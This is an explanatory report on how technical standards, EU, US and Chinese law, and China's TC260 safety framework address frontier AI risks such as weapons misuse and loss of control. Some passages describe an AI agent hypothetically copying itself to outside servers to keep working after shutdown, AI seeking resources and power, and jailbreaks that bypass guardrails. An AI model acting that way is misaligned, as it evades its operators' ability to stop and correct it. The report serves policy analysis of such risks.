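# Frontier AI risks in national technical standards

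## Technical standards, standards bodies and frontier AI risks

In January 2025 TC260, China's national committee for cybersecurity standards, published a draft plan that mapped 24 current and future AI safety standards, including future ones on the loss of human control over AI systems. Two months later a committee under the industry ministry published its own draft plan, with related topics and a timetable of two to three years. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* (2025), a newsletter on Chinese AI policy, covered both plans together under a heading about frontier risks, which are the risks of very large harm from the most capable AI models.

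A technical standard is a published document in which a recognised body sets out terms, methods or requirements for repeated use. Engineers have relied on standards for over a century, for things like screw threads, electrical plugs and crash helmets, but AI standards are recent. Many of them cover vocabulary and good management inside companies rather than risks such as weapons or a system that nobody can switch off. How much a standards body has done about these risks depends on the kind of document it is writing, how far the work has progressed, and whether anyone checks AI models or their developers against the result.

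### Frontier AI and its risks

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, so the set changes whenever a developer releases a stronger model. *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (2024), a policy paper on government bodies that work on AI safety, defines the term more narrowly as highly capable foundation models (models on which many different products can be built) that could have sufficiently dangerous capabilities. The two definitions mostly cover the same systems, but under the narrower one, somebody has to judge whether a model could have such capabilities before knowing whether a standard for frontier AI applies to it.

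A catastrophic risk is a risk of harm on a very large scale, such as thousands of deaths or the lasting failure of a country's power grid. A frontier risk is a catastrophic risk that arises from the capabilities of frontier AI, which can happen through misuse or loss of control. Misuse risk is the risk that a person deliberately uses a model to cause harm. For example, a criminal group might use a model to find flaws in the control software of water utilities and write code to exploit them. Misuse also includes getting a model's help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons.

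Loss of control is a situation in which people can no longer direct, correct or stop an AI system. It can happen without anyone intending harm. For example, an AI agent (a system that carries out tasks on computers without step-by-step instructions) told to keep a service running might copy itself to outside servers and continue working there after its operators shut down the original.

Frontier AI risks tend to increase as models become more capable, because a more capable model is also more useful to an attacker and harder to contain. By contrast, an ordinary product fault, such as a bank's credit model turning down reliable borrowers, would be fixed by a more accurate model.

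Attacks on an AI system are another separate problem. If someone puts stickers on a stop sign so that a car's vision model reads it as a speed limit sign, the AI system is the target, whereas in the water-utility case it is the attacker's tool. The two problems overlap in jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to answer requests it would normally refuse, because the attack on the model makes misuse possible. A title like "AI security requirements" therefore doesn't show whether the document addresses frontier risk at all.

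### Four kinds of standard

*A Plan for Global Engagement on AI Standards* (2024), by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), defines a standard as a document "established by consensus and approved by a recognized body" that gives rules, guidelines or characteristics for common and repeated use. This is the usual definition, and it comes from a vocabulary guide by the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). Under this definition, a standard need not be strict, concern safety or be compulsory. Most standards are not binding until a law or contract refers to them.

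A terminology standard defines the words used in a field. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence concepts and terminology* (2022) does this for AI, partly to help people who write other standards.

A process or management standard sets out how an organisation should work, including who is responsible for what, which risks it assesses and when, and which records it keeps. An example is ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, which covers management systems for organisations that develop or use AI.

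A test-method standard describes how to measure something so that different laboratories get comparable results. For example, ISO/IEC TS 4213, published in 2022, covers how to measure the performance of classifiers, which are models that sort inputs into categories.

A performance limit states a result that a product must reach or must not exceed, as when a toy standard caps the lead in paint. For frontier models, *The Role of AI Safety Institutes* proposes safety thresholds as a standard that like-minded countries could develop together. The paper builds on a scheme by Christopher Thomas and Florian Ostmann, which also has a category for interface standards that let devices exchange data. NIST points out that AI systems often work without common interfaces, so this category has mattered less for AI than it did for telephones or the internet.

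A limit is of little use unless the parties agree on how to measure it and what the terms of the measurement mean, so committees tend to define terms first. By June 2024, the joint ISO and IEC subcommittee for AI, SC 42, had published 28 documents and had 33 in progress. By NIST's count, only 3 of the published documents and 4 of those in progress focused on measurement, covering topics such as data quality and the robustness of neural networks.

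### Who writes standards

In most countries, one national body oversees standards work at home and represents the country abroad. The American National Standards Institute (ANSI) does this for the United States. These national bodies are the members of ISO, and national committees are the members of the IEC. ISO and the IEC are private organisations in which each country's delegation has an equal vote. The European bodies CEN and CENELEC have a similar structure and are writing the standards that support the EU's AI Act.

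Engineers and companies can also take part in associations and industry consortia without going through a country. The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE) writes AI standards this way, though *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* describes its participants as disproportionately American. The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a United Nations agency, wants a larger role in AI. Critics say its procedures let through weak or politically motivated proposals, and several important participants, including some large US companies, have dropped out.

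According to ANSI's *Developing Standards within ISO*, an industry or other interested group normally raises the need for a new standard with its country's ISO member, which takes it to ISO. Governments differ considerably in how much they steer this process. In the United States, private organisations lead and federal agencies are one participant among many, while NIST notes that some other governments direct their stakeholders to develop particular standards. A government that steers its committees can also publish a single national list of the standards they will write, which may be one reason why China produced such lists early.

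### From proposal to published standard

ISO/IEC (2026) set out their procedure in Part 1 of the ISO/IEC *Directives*, the rulebook for their committees. ISO (2026) announced in May that the current edition would take effect on 5 October 2026. National bodies have their own procedures, but *Standards at a glance*, a British introduction to the subject from the AI Standards Hub, finds the same broad steps in all of them. In the table below, "participating members" are the national bodies that have agreed to work actively in a given committee.

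| Step | What happens | Time under the ISO/IEC rules |
|---|---|---|
| Proposal | Two-thirds of the participating members that vote must approve, and four or five of them (depending on the committee's size) must promise experts | 12-week ballot, or 8 weeks if the committee's chair decides so |
| Working draft | A working group of experts writes the text until it reaches consensus | No fixed period |
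| Committee draft | National bodies comment, and the chair judges whether there is consensus | 8 to 16 weeks for each draft |
| Enquiry draft | All national bodies vote: two-thirds of participating members must be in favour, and no more than a quarter of all votes against | 12 weeks |
| Final draft | The same bodies vote again under the same thresholds, unless the enquiry draft passed and needs no technical changes | 6 weeks |
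| Publication | The central office corrects errors and issues the standard | Within 6 weeks |
| Review | The committee confirms, revises, amends or withdraws the standard | Within 5 years for a first edition |

The default periods for comments and votes add up to 38 weeks, so even a committee that agreed on every word from the start would need about nine months. A committee can reduce this to 20 weeks of voting by holding an eight-week proposal ballot and skipping the committee draft and the final vote. In practice, drafting takes up most of the time. The central office automatically cancels a project that has not reached the final-draft stage, when the last vote takes place, within 36 months. An international standard can receive one extension of up to 12 months.

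Under these rules, consensus means general agreement without sustained opposition, on matters of substance, from any important part of the interests concerned. It does not require unanimity. The committee's leaders must hear such opposition and try to resolve it, but they may go ahead if they fail. According to ISO's guide to voting, members of a working group act as independent experts, not as national delegates. Countries state their positions at the committee stage and in the later ballots.

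Committees that cannot wait for a full standard, or cannot agree on one, can publish other kinds of documents. A Technical Specification suits a subject that is still developing. It can contain requirements, and after drafting it needs only one eight-week ballot and a two-thirds majority. A Publicly Available Specification answers an urgent market need, passes by simple majority and lasts six years at most. A Technical Report cannot contain requirements. Because frontier AI is so unsettled, committees seem more likely to address it first in these documents than in a full standard.

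A committee can start revising a standard at any time, but the process is slower than it looks in the table because a revision is a new project that goes through drafting and voting again. After the first review, each confirmation can extend a standard's life by up to 12 years. The AI Standards Hub expects AI standards to need updating or replacement more often than every five years, the customary interval.

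### Conformity assessment

Conformity assessment is the testing, auditing or certification that shows whether a product or an organisation meets a standard. The developer may do it and issue a declaration, a customer may do it before buying, or an independent body may do it and issue a certificate.

The meaning of a positive result depends on the kind of standard. Nobody can certify a model against a vocabulary standard. Under a management standard, an auditor checks whether a company has the required procedures and follows them, but the certificate doesn't measure what any particular model can do. A laboratory that applies a test method reports a score, and somebody else must decide whether the score is acceptable. Only a standard that sets a performance limit lets the model itself pass or fail.

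Assessment also needs resources that the standard may not supply, which NIST says include datasets, benchmarks, verification tools and assessment procedures. In 2024, NIST listed conformity assessment and test datasets among the AI topics that needed more scientific work before standardisation. Evidence of use is also hard to find, because most standards bodies do not track their standards after publication, beyond perhaps counting downloads or sales.

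### Plans and the stages of coverage

A standardisation plan is a standards body's or ministry's list of the standards it has, is writing and intends to write in a field. Its entries may be only titles. At ISO and the IEC, a committee's work programme and strategic business plan together serve this purpose. The work programme lists the committee's projects, and the business plan gives its view of emerging needs.

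People easily confuse plans with risk frameworks, guidance documents and standards. A risk framework sorts the risks in a field and outlines how to handle them. Examples include NIST's AI Risk Management Framework of January 2023 and TC260's AI Safety Governance Framework of September 2024. A guidance document advises on how to carry out a task, and a single agency can issue it without a vote by outside members. NIST describes guidelines as quicker to produce than standards, less prescriptive and usually based on a less thorough consensus, though they can later become the basis of a standard. A standard has been through the recognised body's approval procedure, which is the safest way to identify one. Titles can be misleading, since ISO/IEC 23894 is a full international standard but has "guidance on risk management" in its title.

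"Covering" a frontier risk can therefore mean anything from a line in a framework to a test that a developer has to run. Six stages lie along the way:

1. Named in a framework: an authority recognises the risk, and nobody has yet undertaken to write a standard on it.
2. Listed as a planned standard: a standardisation plan has an entry that addresses the risk.
3. Approved as a project: a committee has agreed to do the work and has people to do it.
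4. Drafted: a text exists that others can read and criticise.
5. Published: the body has approved the text and issued it.
6. Used in assessment: developers, auditors or regulators test or audit against it.

The step from the second stage to the third is easy to overlook. For example, TC260's draft plan proposed a guide to building safety guardrails against loss of control, but Concordia AI could not tell whether anyone was actively writing it. ISO and IEC committees can also add a "preliminary work item" to their work programmes to study a subject that is not yet ready for drafting. These items belong at the second stage, and they lapse if no proposal follows within 24 months.

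Projects can also be cancelled and published standards withdrawn. Some developers already assess severe risks under their own policies, such as OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, without waiting for standards. A standard at a late stage is not necessarily demanding. A published vocabulary that defines "loss of control" has reached the fifth stage but contains no requirements for developers, while a draft limit on dangerous capabilities, still at the fourth stage, could stop a release if a regulator adopted it.

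## How a standard differs from a binding rule, and how it gains legal force

Under the World Trade Organization's Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade, a document that sets product requirements is a technical regulation if compliance is mandatory and a standard if it is not. A standard gains legal force through a legislature, a regulator, a customer or a court, and the consequences for an AI developer depend heavily on which one.

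AI companies have also made public commitments, which are neither standards nor regulations. On 29 September 2026, for example, President Trump and executives of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence.

### Standards, commitments and regulations compared

| | Voluntary standard | Company commitment | Regulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who writes it | Experts and delegates in a recognised standards body | Companies, sometimes together with a government | A legislature, or an agency with powers from the legislature |
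| Who must follow it | Nobody, until a law or contract refers to it | The companies that signed, but usually without a legal duty | Everyone within its scope |
| How breaches come to light | Tests and audits that a developer or customer arranges | Company disclosures, press reports, auditors that the company hires | Compulsory reports, inspections, whistleblowers |
| Penalty | Loss of a certificate or a sale | Bad publicity | Fines, orders, bans on sale |
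| How it changes | A committee drafts and votes on a revision | Signatories revise or abandon it | The legislature amends it, or an agency makes a new rule |

The accord's signatories agreed to four layers of controls, quoted at length in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). Each company is to monitor its models' capabilities and alignment (roughly, whether a model behaves as its developers intend) in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. An internal team will check that these controls work, an independent outside auditor or evaluator will check them again, and a board committee will oversee the process.

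However, the signatories did not choose a common auditor or testing method, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out. Two companies could both comply with the accord using tests of very different difficulty. The signatories agreed to meet regularly to establish "standards and best practices", but these would not be technical standards unless a recognised body approved them. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, reports that the accord creates no new regulatory requirements. Trump called it "morally binding". The signatories said "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations".

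The accord followed another voluntary scheme, which developers can decline to join without breaking any rule. Fortune (2026) reported that Trump signed an executive order in June 2026 that lets the federal government examine the most advanced models for national security risks for up to a month before their release.

Breaking a public promise can still have legal consequences. The US Federal Trade Commission can act against companies that deceive consumers, and it has done so when companies published privacy policies and then did not follow them. It would probably find it harder to act over a promise as general as "robust internal controls", because it would need to show what consumers took the promise to mean.

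A statute applies whether or not a developer agrees to it, and the state can enforce it with powers that standards bodies lack. In the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53, most duties fall on "large frontier developers", companies with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The state can learn of a breach from developers, who must report critical safety incidents, such as a loss of control that injures someone, within 15 days of discovering them. It can also learn of one from safety staff, whom the law protects from retaliation if they report serious dangers to the authorities. The Attorney General can then sue a large developer for up to $1 million per violation.

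Statutes can be hard to update, though. Under California's SB 53, the Department of Technology must recommend each year from 2027 whether to change definitions such as "frontier model", partly in light of international standards, but only the legislature can change them. *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, criticises the law on this point. It calls for a federal law under which agencies could start formal standard-setting and hold companies to the results, so that they could revise technical details without waiting for a new statute. The European Union already has a similar arrangement, except that private standards bodies write most of the detail.

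### The European Union: presumption of conformity

EU product safety laws state what a product must achieve and leave the technical details to standards. *Making digital regulation work* (2025), a study of standards under the AI Act, explains that the Act follows this model, the New Legislative Framework. Legislators kept the requirements for high-risk AI systems abstract so that industry experts could turn them into more specific instructions.

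The European Commission first asks the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC to write a standard. They draft and approve the text, and the Commission checks whether it covers the relevant legal requirements. If it does, the Commission publishes a reference to the standard in the EU's Official Journal. Authorities must then presume that a product that meets the standard also meets the corresponding legal requirements, which is called the presumption of conformity. A standard has this effect only after publication in the Official Journal, according to *Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act* by the Commission's Joint Research Centre.

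The presumption shifts the burden of argument from the developer to the regulator. For example, the AI Act requires high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, to reach an "appropriate" level of accuracy. Suppose a harmonised standard sets an accuracy test. A developer whose system passes no longer has to explain why its accuracy is appropriate, and a regulator that disagrees has to show why passing is not enough. The presumption covers only what the standard covers, so passing the accuracy test would not help the developer in a dispute about cybersecurity.

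Following the standard remains optional, as the Carnegie Endowment (2024) explains. A developer can prove compliance another way, but then has to build the argument from scratch.

Article 40 makes the same mechanism available for general-purpose models, according to *EU AI Act EUAI-Art.40-42*, a summary by the compliance company The Art of Service. The duties closest to frontier risk are in Article 55, which covers general-purpose models "with systemic risk", meaning those with the most advanced capabilities, whose harms could spread widely across the EU. The Act presumes a model has such capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold. The Commission can adjust this number without a new law.

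A provider of such a model (the Act's term for the company that develops it and puts it on the market) has four main duties under Article 55:

- evaluate the model using standardised protocols and tools that reflect the state of the art, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model behave dangerously;
- assess and reduce systemic risks;
- document and report serious incidents;
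- protect the model and its physical infrastructure against attack.

These duties began to apply on 2 August 2025, before any harmonised standard for them existed. *An Introduction to the Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI* (artificialintelligenceact.eu) puts the arrival of standards at August 2027 or later. Without interim guidance, providers would have had binding duties for at least two years with no agreed account of how to meet them.

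The Code of Practice fills this gap. Independent experts drafted it with contributions from model providers and others, and the Commission published it on 10 July 2025. *EU AI Act* (2025), by the law firm Jones Day, describes the code as a voluntary document with three chapters, on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety and security chapter applies only to providers of models with systemic risk.

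Under Articles 55 and 56, a provider may rely on the Code to demonstrate compliance, but this is weaker than a presumption of conformity. Recital 117, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces, treats codes as a "central tool" until a harmonised standard is available and the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models, has assessed it as suitable. If the standards bodies fail to deliver what the Commission asked for, Article 41 allows the Commission to write its own "common specifications", which carry the same presumption as a harmonised standard.

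Providers don't have to sign the Code, and Meta announced in July 2025 that it would not. According to The Art of Service's *EU AI Act EUAI-Art.56*, a provider that neither adheres to an approved code nor meets a harmonised standard must demonstrate "alternative adequate means of compliance". It may choose a different method, but must still meet the underlying duties.

The Commission could not fine providers of general-purpose AI models during the first year that the EU AI Act's obligations applied to them. Its enforcement powers over these models began on 2 August 2026. It can now demand documents under Article 91 and, under Article 92, evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. Under Article 93 it can require a provider to reduce a serious systemic risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Article 101 allows fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover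 or €15 million, whichever is higher, so the 3% limit applies to any company with turnover above €500 million.

When the Commission sets a fine, it must take into account any commitments the provider made under a code of practice. The Code therefore has some legal weight even though it is voluntary. Models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

### China: mandatory and recommended standards

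Some Chinese standards are binding from the start. Under China's Standardization Law, companies must follow mandatory national standards, which have the prefix GB, and may not make, sell or import products that don't meet them. In the World Trade Organization's terms, these mandatory standards are technical regulations. Companies may choose whether to follow GB/T standards, where the T stands for *tuijian*, "recommended".

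Committees also use the GB/Z series of technical guidance documents while a technology is still changing. SESEC, a European office that follows Chinese standards, describes a batch of ten drafts on AI chips and computing in *SAC/SC42 (Artificial Intelligence) April Updates* (2026). Seven of the ten were GB/Z documents, which SESEC says is because the technology is immature.

GB 45438-2025 is a mandatory standard on labels for AI-generated content. It took effect on 1 September 2025, alongside government measures that require online services to apply the labels. Services must mark AI-generated text, images, audio and video with labels that users can notice, and must put further information in the file's metadata. The requirements are quite specific. For example, the characters of a text label on an image must be at least 5% as high as the image's shortest side, which an inspector could measure.

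Frontier risks are much harder to put into this form, because a requirement has to be both checkable by an inspector and informative about the risk. GB 45438-2025 has no requirements about dangerous capabilities, and nobody has an equally simple way to measure whether a model could escape its operators' control. The law itself seems to allow such requirements, since the permitted grounds for a mandatory standard include human safety and national security.

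Recommended standards can gain force through the regulators that use them. According to China Briefing (2026), a business publication, Chinese regulators frequently use GB/T standards as the technical benchmark for compliance with binding laws, such as the Cybersecurity Law and the Interim Measures on generative AI services. The penalties come from those laws. For example, under the Personal Information Protection Law, a company that mishandles personal information can be fined up to RMB 50 million (about $7 million) or 5% of the previous year's turnover. Using the standards as a benchmark is regulatory practice, not a legal presumption of compliance as in the EU, so a company has less assurance that meeting the standard will be enough.

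The practice matters more because China has been cautious about new binding AI laws. It dropped a comprehensive AI law from its 2025 legislative agenda in favour of pilots, standards and narrower rules. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* describes how the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, has used TC260 documents to keep its influence over AI instead of rushing out new laws.

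A voluntary standard might also become a requirement in practice. GB/T 46347-2025, published in October 2025, sets out how to grade an organisation's management of AI risks, from "initial" to "optimization". The China Electronics Standardization Institute has announced pilot assessments in the software, internet, finance and defence industries. SESEC sees this as the start of a familiar pattern in which voluntary standards become de facto requirements for market access, and expects state-affiliated and large private companies to begin asking their suppliers for assessments.

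This is a forecast, and SESEC gives no example of a company that has lost business because it lacked an assessment. Even if the forecast is right, the effect on frontier risk could be small. The standard grades organisations, not models, and the core risks it lists are discrimination, data bias, privacy infringement, misuse of deepfakes and "information cocoons", in which people see only content that matches their existing interests.

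### The United States: two state laws

The United States has no general equivalent of the EU's harmonised standards. Two state laws on frontier AI mention standards, but they require less than they may appear to.

SB 53 requires a large frontier developer to publish a frontier AI framework (the statute's term for a frontier safety framework) describing how the company "approaches" ten topics. The first is "incorporating national standards, international standards, and industry-consensus best practices", according to Public.Law's copy of *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*. The clause does not name a standard or require anyone to adopt one. A developer that explained why it found the existing standards unsuitable would probably satisfy the clause.

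Earlier in the same section, the California Legislature uses stronger wording, which requires the developer to "write, implement," and "comply with" its framework. A developer that breaks its own framework can face the $1 million penalty. If a company commits in its framework to testing models against a particular standard, that company is legally required to follow the standard, but its competitors are not. The company can withdraw the commitment later, but it must publish the revised framework and a justification within 30 days. One drawback is that a cautious company has a reason not to promise much.

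SB 53 also has a narrow provision that resembles the EU's presumption. California's Office of Emergency Services may designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose incident reporting rules are at least as strict as the state's. A developer can declare that it will follow the federal document instead. Following it then counts as compliance with the state's reporting rules, and failing to follow it violates SB 53. Voluntary federal guidance could therefore become binding on any developer that chose it. An ISO standard on model testing would not qualify, because the provision covers only federal documents and only incident reporting.

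Illinois went further with SB 315, which its governor signed on 7 July 2026. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* has the same clause on standards as California's law, but from 2028 it also requires large frontier developers to hire an independent auditor every year. The law firm Latham & Watkins (2026) calls this a first among US state laws. The firm puts the maximum penalty at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, and only the state's Attorney General can enforce the law.

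The audits measure "compliance with the requirements of this Section", meaning the section on frameworks and transparency. That section requires a developer to comply with its own framework, so the auditor will largely compare the company's conduct with a document the company wrote. For example, if a company promises in its framework to test every new model for its ability to help with biological weapons, the auditor can check whether it ran the tests and acted on the results as promised. But the section sets no capability threshold at which a developer must stop, so a company could pass by following a lenient framework.

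Auditors must work in line with "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". The phrase is familiar from financial auditing, where it concerns matters like independence, evidence and reporting. The Illinois General Assembly did not name any standard for auditing the safety of frontier models. If a standards body published one and auditors widely adopted it, it could become "generally accepted" without any change to the law.

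### Contracts, procurement and negligence

Customers can make a standard binding without any new law. If a contract requires the supplier to meet a standard, failing to meet it is a breach, and the customer may be able to withhold payment, end the contract or claim damages. China Briefing expects this with a July 2026 TC260 draft on grading the security of AI applications, which state-owned enterprises and regulated industries may write into their tenders before it has any legal force. A large buyer's requirement can also affect what other customers get, because training a separate frontier model for one buyer would be very expensive.

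In the United States, the National Technology Transfer and Advancement Act of 1995 directs federal agencies to use standards from private consensus bodies where practical, instead of writing their own. Agencies can also make government guidance binding by including it in a contract. For example, defence contractors that handle certain sensitive information must follow NIST Special Publication 800-171, a set of security requirements that would not bind them without the contract. In 2025 one contractor, MORSECORP, agreed to pay $4.6 million to settle allegations that it had claimed payment without meeting its cybersecurity obligations.

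An agency that buys frontier AI could write a testing standard into its contracts in the same way. Such a contract might override state law, because California's SB 53 does not apply where it "strictly conflicts" with a contract between a federal body and a frontier developer.

Standards can also matter in negligence law, under which someone who causes harm by failing to take reasonable care may have to compensate the victim. US courts often accept industry standards as evidence of what reasonable care requires, but a defendant who met the standard can still lose. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), a federal appeals court held a tugboat company liable for cargo barges that sank in a storm. Its tugs had no working radios to receive weather warnings, and the court found this negligent even though most tugs at the time had none either. By the same reasoning, a developer could be negligent even if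 it follows the same weak standard as all its competitors.

Breaking a statute is usually stronger evidence of negligence than ignoring a standard. In many states, a violation creates a presumption of negligence or establishes it outright if the legislature meant to prevent the kind of harm that occurred. SB 53 leaves other legal claims open, since its duties add to those under existing law. Victims would still have to prove that the developer's failure caused their injury, which may be difficult if, for example, an attacker used a model for only one step of a cyberattack.

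### The same requirement in three forms

Suppose a document requires developers, before releasing a frontier model, to have an outside team test whether the model can attack an industrial control system without human help, and to record the results. A developer with annual turnover of €10 billion releases a model in the EU and the United States without running the test.

If a developer skips a test required only by a voluntary standard, the standards body does nothing and may never find out. But the developer cannot truthfully claim to meet the standard, and it may lose customers that ask for a certificate. If someone later uses the model to shut down a water utility, the victims' lawyers can present the standard as evidence that a careful developer would have run the test. If the developer promised in its SB 53 framework to follow the standard, California can seek a penalty even if no attack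 happens.

If the requirement is in a harmonised standard under the AI Act, skipping the test is lawful in itself, but the developer loses the presumption of conformity. It then has to show the Commission that it met its duty to evaluate the model by other means. It might do so with a different test that gives equally good evidence about cyberattacks. If it did no adequate testing, it has broken Article 55, and the Commission can order it to reduce the risk or take the model off the market, or can fine it up to €300 million.

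If a statute requires the test, the developer breaks the law by releasing the model without it. Running a different test is no defence unless the statute allows one, and the authorities can act before an accident happens. But the legislature sets the penalty, and it can be small for a large company. At California's maximum of $1 million per violation, a single breach would cost this developer roughly 0.01% of its annual turnover. It could therefore lose more by ignoring the optional European standard than by breaking the statute.

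## How China's standards committee defines frontier risks

China first described a loss of human control over AI in a government-backed safety framework in September 2024, according to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*. That framework was version 1.0 of TC260's AI Safety Governance Framework. Version 2.0 followed on 15 September 2025. *AI Guideline for Global Collaboration, Risk Management* (Lin, 2025) describes it as joint work by the government, research organisations and leading companies. Version 3.0 is dated 14 September 2026, and the Cyberspace Administration of China guided its drafting, according to the official release notice, Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026).

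The framework is not a standard and is not binding, so a frontier risk that appears only there is still at the first of the six stages of coverage. Wen Yuheng, a law professor interviewed in China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026), calls version 3.0 a benchmark that regulators may follow when they supervise AI products. In *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, an analysis of version 2.0 for the Carnegie Endowment, Sheehan and Singer (2025) compare the framework to NIST's AI Risk Management Framework but expect China to turn its framework into binding standards and regulatory tools much faster.

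A committee writing a standard from the framework would need to know what counts as the risk and what a developer must do about it, in terms an outsider could check.

### One word for safety and security

TC260, China's cybersecurity standards committee, also writes about AI escaping human control. The Chinese word *anquan* in its name means both safety (protection from accidents) and security (protection from attackers). The official English on the cover of TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) translates the word as "Safety" in the title and as part of "Cybersecurity" in the committee's name. TC260 also uses it for national security and "ideological security", so its list of risks extends well beyond frontier AI.

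TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)* (2024) lists 26 risks. Only three are frontier risks: AI used in cyberattacks, AI used to develop weapons, and AI that becomes uncontrollable. The other 23 include invented facts, biased algorithms, leaks of personal data, "cognitive warfare" through fake news, and disruption of the "traditional social order". Another is that certain countries use export restrictions to cut off China's supply of chips, software and tools.

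Version 3.0 lists the supply-chain clause among the "inherent" risks of AI, as version 1.0 did. The South Korean outlet OhmyNews calls the clause the most notable item in version 3.0. The outlet also says that Americans worry about technology escaping human control, while China worries about technology escaping the order of the state and society, and counts American export controls among the threats.

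The breadth of *anquan* makes tests hard to write. In version 3.0, TC260 warns of attackers who use malicious instructions to bypass a model's guardrails and make it produce illegal information. The same guardrails might have to block both banned political content and instructions for making a nerve agent. A model could be very good at blocking the political content but poor at blocking the nerve agent instructions, so a single score for guardrails would reveal little about frontier risk.

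### Are the countermeasures specific enough to check?

TC260 pairs the risks it identifies with technical countermeasures, which Sheehan and Singer see as the core of the framework. The table shows the main pairs for frontier risks in the first two editions. The entries for version 1.0 come from TC260's English text, and those for version 2.0 come from Sheehan and Singer and from The Straits Times.

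| Risk | Version | How TC260 describes it | Countermeasure |
|---|---|---|---|
| CBRN misuse | 1.0 | Non-experts need much less skill to design, make, obtain and use nuclear, biological and chemical weapons and missiles | Limit services to the user's real purpose, remove features open to abuse, and trace end use |
| CBRN misuse | 2.0 | Extremists and terrorists may get weapons knowledge from AI systems, including through retrieval | Keep sensitive weapons data out of training |
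| Cyber misuse | 1.0 | AI automates attacks or makes them more efficient, for example by finding flaws or writing malicious code | Protect the running model against interference and tampering |
| Open-model misuse | 2.0 | Criminals can more easily train "malicious models" | Strengthen assessment of how security flaws spread from foundation and open-source models |
| Loss of control | 1.0 | AI may gather resources, copy itself, become self-aware and try to take control from humans | Emergency controls for AI in key sectors |
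| Loss of control | 2.0 | A sudden leap in intelligence may come before AI gathers resources, copies itself and seeks power | Circuit breakers and "one-click control" for extreme situations |

The rule on weapons data is the most concrete of these countermeasures. An auditor could search a developer's training data for particular documents if told which ones to look for. But TC260 doesn't define "sensitive data", and defining it is difficult because much of the relevant knowledge is dual-use, meaning it has both peaceful and military uses. Virology papers, for example, can help vaccine researchers as well as terrorists. A developer could therefore claim to comply after removing only a few weapons manuals, while a stricter one might remove large parts of biology.

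Even perfect filtering of the training data might leave the risk in place, because a system can also look up documents while it answers a question. TC260 warns about this technique, called retrieval-augmented generation, in version 2.0. Measuring the risk directly would require testing whether the finished system helps people with weapons tasks.

TC260 had already included the data rule in version 1.0, in almost the same words, but that edition's closing table pairs the rule with harmful training data and data leaks. For weapons misuse, the table lists service limits and tracing how people use the system. A company that runs a model on its own servers could keep records of that use, but the developer of a model that anyone can download usually can't see who is using it.

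The cyber risk and its countermeasure in version 1.0 are mismatched in a more basic way, because the risk is attacks that use the model, while the countermeasure deals with attacks on the model itself. A developer could prevent all tampering with a model that still writes phishing emails for anyone who asks. TC260 also mentions AI-designed cyber weapons under dual-use technology, and the countermeasures there, such as removing features open to abuse, fit the problem better.

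Version 1.0 covers security flaws that pass from a foundation model to products built on it, and it encourages open-source release to strengthen the supply chain. It has no entry on the deliberate misuse of open models. Sheehan and Singer call version 2.0 the first authoritative Chinese discussion of risks from models with open weights (the downloadable parameters that determine how a model behaves), but they find its countermeasure "unsatisfying". The countermeasure mainly concerns flaws that spread by accident, although the stated risk is that criminals will retrain the model on purpose. It also gives no baseline from which assessment should be "strengthened", so it is hard to see how a developer could fail to meet it. A checkable version might require developers to retrain their own models on harmful material before release and report how many safeguards survive.

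For loss of control, the first edition calls for emergency measures only where AI is used in key sectors, such as government departments and critical infrastructure. This recommendation doesn't cover a developer testing an unreleased model in its own laboratory, even though a model could escape from there. Parts of the risk are also hard to test. A laboratory can measure whether a model copies itself to another server, but there is no accepted test for whether it has become self-aware.

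The circuit breaker in version 2.0 is better suited to a standard because an inspector could trigger it and time how long the system takes to stop. TC260 would still have to specify who can trigger it, what counts as an extreme situation, and whether it must also stop copies running elsewhere. A new appendix in that version adds a principle that humans should keep final decision-making authority, with a human control system at "critical stages". A committee would have to define those stages before turning the principle into a standard.

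### The five risk levels

Version 2.0 also introduced a scheme for grading risks. According to Sheehan and Singer, the grade depends on the system's level of intelligence, what people use it for and how widely they use it. OhmyNews lists the scheme's five levels as an addition in version 3.0, but SESEC reports that the grading principles date from version 2.0.

For example, a program that recommends films to a few hundred people would presumably get a low grade, while the same underlying model would get a higher one if it controlled a province's electricity supply. In version 3.0, TC260 says countermeasures should match the grade. It wants each sector's regulators to adapt the scheme. Ten days after releasing version 2.0, it invited organisations to help draft a formal standard on grading.

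Sheehan and Singer describe the scheme as "relatively high-level and a bit bureaucratic". It also fits applications better than frontier models. A newly trained model may be highly capable before it has any application or users, so two of the three factors are of little use in grading it. The grade might rise only after deployment, when it would be too late to decide whether to release the model.

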